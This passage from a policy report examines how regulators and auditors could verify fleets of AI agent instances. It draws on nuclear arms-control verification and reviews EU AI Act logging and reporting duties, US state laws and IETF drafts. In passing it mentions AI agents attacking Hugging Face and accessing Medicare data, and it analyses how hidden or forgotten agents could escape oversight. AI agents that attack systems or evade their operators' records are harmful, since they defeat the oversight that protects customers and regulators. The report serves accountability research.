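4. Open one leaf at a time, and let inspectors visit that site and compare it with its entry. An entry can have layers, so that the type of site comes first and the number of warheads only just before the visit.
5. If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it names the coordinates, and North Korea has to open that leaf. If the site is there, inspectors will visit it in due course. If the leaf is empty, they make a special inspection at once.

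The last step tests completeness, and it depends on satellites and inspectors. The cryptography helps less, but it would prevent North Korea from responding to a challenge by adding the site and claiming that it had been on the list all along. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure would give the country a reason to declare everything at the outset.

The more recent *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) proposes a "passport" for each warhead, since warheads move about and are much smaller than missiles or bombers. Whenever a warhead moves, goes in for repair or changes status, its owner sends the other country a commitment to the new passport entry. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the change follows the treaty's rules, for example that a rail journey took between 72 and 80 hours. If a blizzard delays the train, the owner has to declare an exception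 and explain it.

Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, but this link is hidden too, so the other country can't tell which entries concern the same warhead or how many warheads there are. At agreed intervals, it may choose entries and demand to see certain fields. If it also asks for the link, it can begin to piece together one warhead's history.

The passport would suit agent instances quite well. An instance's entries could record its start, each change of model or permission, and its end. An auditor could open a few of these histories without seeing the rest. But a passport can't reveal a warhead that was never issued one. Perry relies on the existing American and Russian inventory databases and expects them to be accurate because a country that kept false records might lose track of a weapon, and foreign intelligence might notice the discrepancy.

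### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The first of those reasons is weak for a freight broker. Losing track of a warhead would be a catastrophe, but a firm can lose track of an agent and carry on for months, as the survey suggests many do. The second depends on outside surveillance. Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, but an auditor usually needs the broker's consent, or a legal order, to see its gateway logs or usage records. Counterparties are the main exception, because they have their own records of the agents they dealt with.

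An agent also has no map coordinates for an auditor to check. Every undeclared nuclear site must be somewhere on the grid, so an inspector can demand an answer about any of its 151,200 points. For an agent, the nearest equivalent to a location is probably its credential. A customer who received a suspicious message could name the key that signed it, and the broker would have to show whether that key was on its list. This works only after someone has encountered the agent, and only if the agent used its own key.

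A greater difficulty is that an agent may be gone before the inspectors arrive, whereas a nuclear site will normally still be there. If the broker's entry for a suspicious key is empty, a special inspection of the broker's servers the next morning may find nothing, because the agent finished its work and disappeared within a minute. Inspectors have to rely on records that somebody kept before the challenge, so the bank's statement and the providers' logs matter more here than access to the broker's premises.

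The chance of detection affects whether the broker has a reason to be honest. Suppose that an unlisted agent would earn it £20,000 and an auditor has a 5 per cent chance of finding the agent. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the penalty is more than

$$\frac{£20{,}000}{0.05} = £400{,}000.$$

If better records raised the chance to 50 per cent, £40,000 would be enough. The argument that exposure encourages complete declarations is therefore much weaker for agents that leave few traces, and it does not apply to agents the broker has forgotten.

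An auditor might borrow one feature of the North Korean plan, in which Philippe and colleagues would have the country stop moving weapons between sites during verification. The broker could not freeze its fleet for months, but it could do so for ten minutes. The auditor could ask without warning for every listed instance to stop, then check the bank, the gateway and the providers' usage records for agents still at work. Some hauliers would have to wait for their answers during the pause. Nobody seems to have tried this on a fleet. It would work best for finding agents the broker had forgotten, since a broker that was hiding agents could stop those too.

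## What do laws and standards require operators to reveal, and what may they withhold?

An auditor who wants the freight broker's gateway logs needs the broker's consent or a legal power to demand them. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators several such powers, and a few US states require the developers of the largest models to publish safety documents. But these laws regulate models and systems, while an investigator often needs facts about individual instances.

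### Is a fleet one system or many?

The AI Act applies to *AI systems*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definition, which is roughly a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as decisions or recommendations. That could describe one of the broker's instances, a configuration that 200 instances share, or the entire fleet. The Act's rules on logs, registration and regulators' access apply to each system, and none requires a list of instances.

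The broker would probably prefer to count its fleet as one system, because a dozen high-risk systems would need more technical documentation than one. That choice could also narrow what the broker has to examine. The provider of a high-risk system must monitor it in use and, where relevant, analyse its interaction with other AI systems. If each configuration counts as a system, this duty covers a document reader that passes its results to a payment agent. But if the whole fleet is one system, the broker could argue that the duty does not cover those messages because they are internal.

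The Act divides its duties between *providers*, who develop a system and sell it or put it into use under their own name, and *deployers*, who use one. A broker that assembled its own fleet from models A, B and C would probably be both. The Act also covers firms based outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output, as a haulier in Rotterdam does when one of the broker's instances quotes it a price.

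### Which fleets are high-risk?

Most of the duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it serves a purpose the Act lists in areas such as biometrics, education, employment and critical infrastructure. Quoting freight prices, booking lorries and paying invoices are not on the list.

The broker could still run a high-risk system unintentionally. The employment area includes systems that allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, and its title mentions access to self-employment. If some instances offered loads to self-employed drivers according to how often each had been late, that part of the fleet might be high-risk. An instance that can pay £50,000 to a stranger would not be, because the list is based on a system's purpose, not its permissions. The high-risk label is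 therefore a poor guide to which of the broker's instances could do the most damage.

A provider that concludes a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk must still register it. The European Commission tried and failed to abolish this duty, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), although legislators simplified the information required. Without the duty, a company could have kept a system off the public register by judging for itself that the system was not high-risk.

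These rules are not yet in force. The amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They postponed the duties for the listed purposes from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties for regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. The postponement does not formally cover registration, which is in a later part of the same chapter. But it does cover the test for which systems are high-risk, so providers presumably have little to register before December 2027.

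High-risk systems already in use when the rules begin to apply are also exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private firm that launched its fleet in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. It is hard to tell what counts as a significant design change in a fleet whose software creates new roles for every request.

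Since August 2026, providers of even ordinary AI systems have had to make sure that people who deal directly with the system know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. A clerk at the haulage firm would learn that the broker's negotiator is an AI, but not which model it runs on or how many other agents there are. If the haulier's own agent negotiated instead, the duty probably would not apply, because no person would be dealing with the system directly.

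### What must the logs record?

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by providers and deployers. For most systems, the article does not specify which fields a log must include, so a log could arguably comply without showing which instance acted, which model version that instance ran or which other instance had started it.

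The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The log must give at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The start and end times are the closest the article comes to requiring a record of instances. A similar rule for payment agents would require a record of even an instance that ran for only twenty seconds.

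Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Suppose the broker's system was high-risk and instance 412 paid a false invoice on 9 January. If six months was a suitable period, the broker could lawfully delete the log in July. A customer who noticed the loss when preparing its accounts in September might find the log gone. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so the customer's lawyers might still learn from it how the payment agents were supposed to work, but not which one had paid the thief.

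Each firm also only has to keep the logs *under its control*. The broker has its gateway's log, the supplier of model B has the requests to its model, and the bank has the payments. The Act does not make anyone responsible for combining these into one record of what the fleet did. Combining them later is difficult if they use different names for the same instance, or if the firms' clocks were not synchronized.

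The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its models and tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If the broker had built such a system with Codex, it could use this rule to ask OpenAI for readable copies of the encrypted messages between subagents. The rule exempts free and open-source tools, except general-purpose models.

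The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. An operator can't do this reliably for a fleet unless it can find every instance, so this provision may require more knowledge of the fleet than the logging rules do. In practice, it may be the best legal reason to keep a complete list of what is running, even though the Act does not mention one.

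### What can the public look up?

The Act sets up an EU database of high-risk systems with the listed purposes. Providers must register themselves and their systems. Public authorities must also register their use of a system, but private deployers don't have to. In Osborne Clarke's text, most of the database must be public, easy to search and machine-readable. The amendments reduce the content of each entry to save companies money, according to the European Parliament's summary.

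A register entry describes a system, so it would look the same whether the system ran as one instance or 4,000. If the broker's system for allocating loads to drivers were on the register, a driver could learn that it existed, but not how many instances were making decisions about drivers or whether they all ran on the same model.

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section of the EU database, which contains fewer details and which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Operators register critical infrastructure systems nationally instead of in the EU database. Legislators have therefore already accepted that a register can show some readers more than others. The public has no procedure under these provisions for challenging the closure, so a person who suspects that a police system has treated them unfairly has to persuade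 an authority to look into it.

### What can a regulator demand?

Regulators have much more access than the public. A competent authority can make a reasoned request for a provider's documentation and any logs the provider controls. National authorities can have full access to the data used to train and test a high-risk system where they need it for their work. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies and have already exhausted other tests or found them insufficient.

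A company generally cannot refuse such a request on grounds of trade secrecy, but Article 78, which has applied since August 2025, requires the authorities to keep what they obtain confidential. If the broker's sixty payment agents belonged to a high-risk system, a regulator could therefore probably see their permissions, while a rival could not. However, the regulator can see only records that exist, and these provisions do not require the broker to make a list of instances.

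Which regulator is in charge depends on who supplied the system. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. National authorities supervise most others, including a fleet that a broker built on other companies' models. If a national authority investigating a fleet can't get the information it needs about a model, it can ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

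The amendments also treat correctness and completeness slightly differently. The AI Office can ask a company for information by *simple request* or by *decision*. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it replies, its answer must be correct and not misleading. A decision must also warn the company that it can be fined for an incomplete answer. If a model developer ran its own high-risk fleet and accurately described 59 of its 60 payment agents but left out the other, its answer would be correct but incomplete. A later article makes incomplete replies to "a request" punishable without distinguishing simple requests from decisions, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the difference.

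Once it has reason to open a case, the AI Office can order a company to explain its systems, give access to them and retain relevant data. It can inspect premises, with a judge's permission where national law requires it, and appoint outside auditors. A company that refuses may have to pay up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay. A retention order would preserve the logs of finished instances only if the Office suspected something before the company deleted those logs.

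The company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the decision. The defrauded customer has fewer rights. The AI Office can act on a complaint, but it may use information gathered under these powers only for the purposes of the Act. Those purposes probably do not include helping a customer sue for £8,000. The customer would see the published decision, which names the parties and gives its main content but may leave out confidential information.

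### When must a company report an incident?

Providers must report *serious incidents* involving high-risk systems without being asked. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. The provider usually has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It must then investigate, and may not alter the system in a way that could spoil the evidence until it has told the authorities. In a fleet, that could mean leaving the relevant instances and their records unchanged.

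The £8,000 payment would probably not qualify, because the broker's payment agents are not high-risk and the loss may not be serious enough. The Medicare access happened in Australia, so it is only a comparison. OpenAI may have waited ten to forty days after learning of it, and most of that range exceeds a 15-day limit.

The Hugging Face break-in shows a larger gap. The Act excludes research and testing before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an unreleased model, in a test that OpenAI had meant to be isolated. The exclusion might cover them even though they attacked a real company. A separate duty to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models might apply to the attackers that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. A law based on what the agents did would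 not need to separate the two groups.

### What do American rules add?

California's SB 53 covers companies that train *frontier models*, defined as models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computational operations. The largest of these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all of them must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties under the law.

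This is a better way to withhold facts than the false answers that Cui and colleagues tested, because the reader knows that something is missing and why, and the original survives for a later investigation. The broker would publish a description of its fleet with the payment limits blacked out and a note that revealing them would help thieves. But the law doesn't apply to the broker, which trains no models, and the documents the law requires describe models rather than the fleets that customers build with them.

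New York's RAISE Act also applies to developers of frontier models and allows redactions. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. Audits would improve California's approach, because an auditor who could read the unredacted original could tell whether a redaction was justified. But an audit of a model's developer would not reveal how many of its customers' instances could make payments.

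The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so it gives the auditors no legal right to see anything, and their access presumably depends on what each company agrees to show them. The investigators at OpenAI were in a similar position.

An earlier federal arrangement is less open. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported in August that the government would not publish its voluntary rules for reviewing new models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling". Fortune acknowledges that the government may have had security reasons. But when the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company has withheld something it agreed to reveal.

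Companies voluntarily publish little about their agents. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, found agent-specific safety documents for only four and no third-party test data for 23. The survey covers products, so even a perfect score would not show how a particular firm had deployed them. It does suggest that a broker would often struggle to get basic safety evidence from its suppliers, even before deciding what to show others.

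### What do the technical standards cover?

A standard could specify what a log contains where a law does not. The IETF, the internet standards body, publishes individual drafts, which anyone can submit. A working group may adopt and develop a draft, and some drafts become finished specifications. Only the finished specifications are stable, and companies can ignore any of these documents unless a law or contract requires otherwise.

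AIMS, a working-group draft on identity for AI agents, lists a minimum set of fields for audit logs, including the agent's identifier, the person or system it acts for, the tool it is trying to use, the action it requests and the time. An auditor could use these fields to answer many of the questions about the £8,000 payment. But the fields describe events, so the log would not show instances that never triggered a logged event, or how many instances were idle.

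Mih, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Accountability*, deal with single actions too. Theirs is an individual draft, last updated in July 2026. It would have separate records answer four questions about an action: whether the agent had permission, which person authorised it, what the agent did, and whether the software enforced the rules correctly. Every record contains the same hash of the action,

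$$d = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{action in a standard format}),$$

so that an auditor can match them. If a manager approved a payment of £8,000 and the agent sent £80,000, the hashes would differ.

The record of the person's approval would suit an operator that wants to keep its fleet private. It proves that a named person, or several people together, approved this exact action before it happened, without identifying the agent. The operator can also hide the person's name behind a commitment and reveal it later. The customer could therefore establish that the broker's finance manager had approved the payment without learning anything about instance 412. The draft also rules out backdated approvals.

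The draft by Mih and colleagues distinguishes records that the operator only signs and keeps from records that it also registers with an outside *transparency service*. Registration shows what the record contained when it was registered and that the operator has not given different versions to different people. The general architecture for such services became a finished IETF specification in June 2026. The draft is far from finished, since the sections on three of its four questions are still placeholders. It states that matching hashes do not prove completeness, and it does not address an operator that refuses to record an action at all.

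The IETF has not settled what an identifier should identify either. Its San Francisco meeting, IETF 127, included an exploratory session on tracing what agents do and how they delegate work. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), by a digital-identity consultant, describes a related discussion between two working groups about the difference between a piece of software and one instance of it. Flanagan points out that a service may need neither identity. Before accepting a booking, the haulier has to know that the agent has authority to make it, and the software's name doesn't establish that.

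The principal rules and drafts differ as follows:

| Rule or draft | What it covers | Who gets the information | What the company may withhold | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU logs | A high-risk system | Regulators, on request | Logs it does not control, and all logs from the public | The regulator |
| EU database | A registered system | The public, or only authorities for policing and migration | Anything the entry does not require | The regulator |
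| California's SB 53 | A frontier model and its developer | The public | Trade secrets and security details, with reasons | The Attorney General |
| AIMS | A logged event | Whoever may read the operator's log | Depends on the contract or law that applies it | Depends on the same |
| Mih and colleagues' draft | An action | Anyone the operator gives the records to | The content behind a hash | A recipient, by refusing the record |

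### What would the broker have to reveal?

Suppose the broker's fleet does no high-risk work. After the £8,000 loss, the customer knows it was dealing with an AI, but the rules described here don't require the broker to keep a log of instance 412 or entitle the customer to demand one. A court hearing the customer's claim might order the broker to hand over relevant records under the ordinary rules of civil procedure, which vary by country. That could be more useful to the customer than any of the AI laws, but the court can't obtain the log if the broker didn't keep one.

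If model B turned out to swap digits in account numbers, a regulator would want a list of the 180 affected instances. The broker might provide one voluntarily, or the supplier of model B might warn its customers. The provider of a high-risk system would have to correct, disable or withdraw it and inform deployers. But no rule considered here guarantees that such a list exists for the broker's payment agents, or that it is complete.

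| Fact about the broker's fleet | Would these rules bring it out? |
|---|---|
| An AI is dealing with the customer | Yes, in the EU, if the customer deals with it in person |
| Which instance paid the thief | Only if the system is high-risk and its log happens to identify instances |
| Which version each instance ran | Only if a regulator has power to ask and the broker kept a record |
| How many instances ran, and which could pay | Only on the same conditions |
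| Whether the three invoice reviewers make the same mistakes | No, because nobody has to test them together |
| Whether five competing agents have one owner | No, because no register links every agent to its owner |
| Which instances the broker left off its own records | No |

The last three rows are the most serious. A regulator could ask about the others if the law gave it authority over ordinary payment agents, but discovering a hidden owner or an unlisted instance would also require someone outside the firm to keep a record.

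### Should the duties be wider?

A modest extension would apply according to what agents are permitted to do rather than what they are used for. It could require any firm whose agents can pay other people more than a certain amount to list every instance that ran, with its model version, permissions, parent, and start and finish times. The firm would keep the list for two years and show it to a regulator on a reasoned request, but the public would not see it.

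The best argument for requiring every broker to keep a list is that the present rules may reward poor records. A broker that keeps a careful list can be ordered to produce it, and a court may use it as evidence of negligence, a risk that a broker with no list avoids. A common duty would remove that advantage and ensure that someone records facts that nobody can reconstruct once an instance has gone.

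Cost is a reasonable objection to a duty to list instances, though storage is a small part of it. If the broker started 1,000 instances a day and each entry took up a kilobyte, two years of entries would fill less than a gigabyte. The expensive part would be changing the software, obtaining accurate version numbers from suppliers and paying people to check the result. Legislators have recently moved towards fewer burdens. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) gives late technical standards as one reason why compliance proved more burdensome than expected. A duty to list instances would have the same problem if it began before anyone had agreed on what an instance is. A payment threshold would at least exempt firms whose agents only draft emails.

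The privacy objection concerns the people an agent works for. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The request reveals much more than a visit to an airline's website would, and if several services recognised the same identifier, they could piece such facts together. The broker's list could leave out instructions and customers' names, which would remove most of this information, but an instance's start time may still be enough to match it to a customer's shipment. Mih and colleagues suggest registering only hashes, and using a different identifier for each relationship wherever nobody needs to connect the records.

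The security objection is strongest against a central collection of lists, which would show a thief where to find every payment agent in the industry. The closed section of the EU database limits who can read the entries but still keeps many of them in one place. Firms could instead keep their own lists and deposit only a hash with the regulator each day. After an incident, the regulator would ask the firm for its entries and could check whether they had changed since the hash was deposited. To find an instance that the firm had never listed, the regulator would still need records from the bank or the model supplier.
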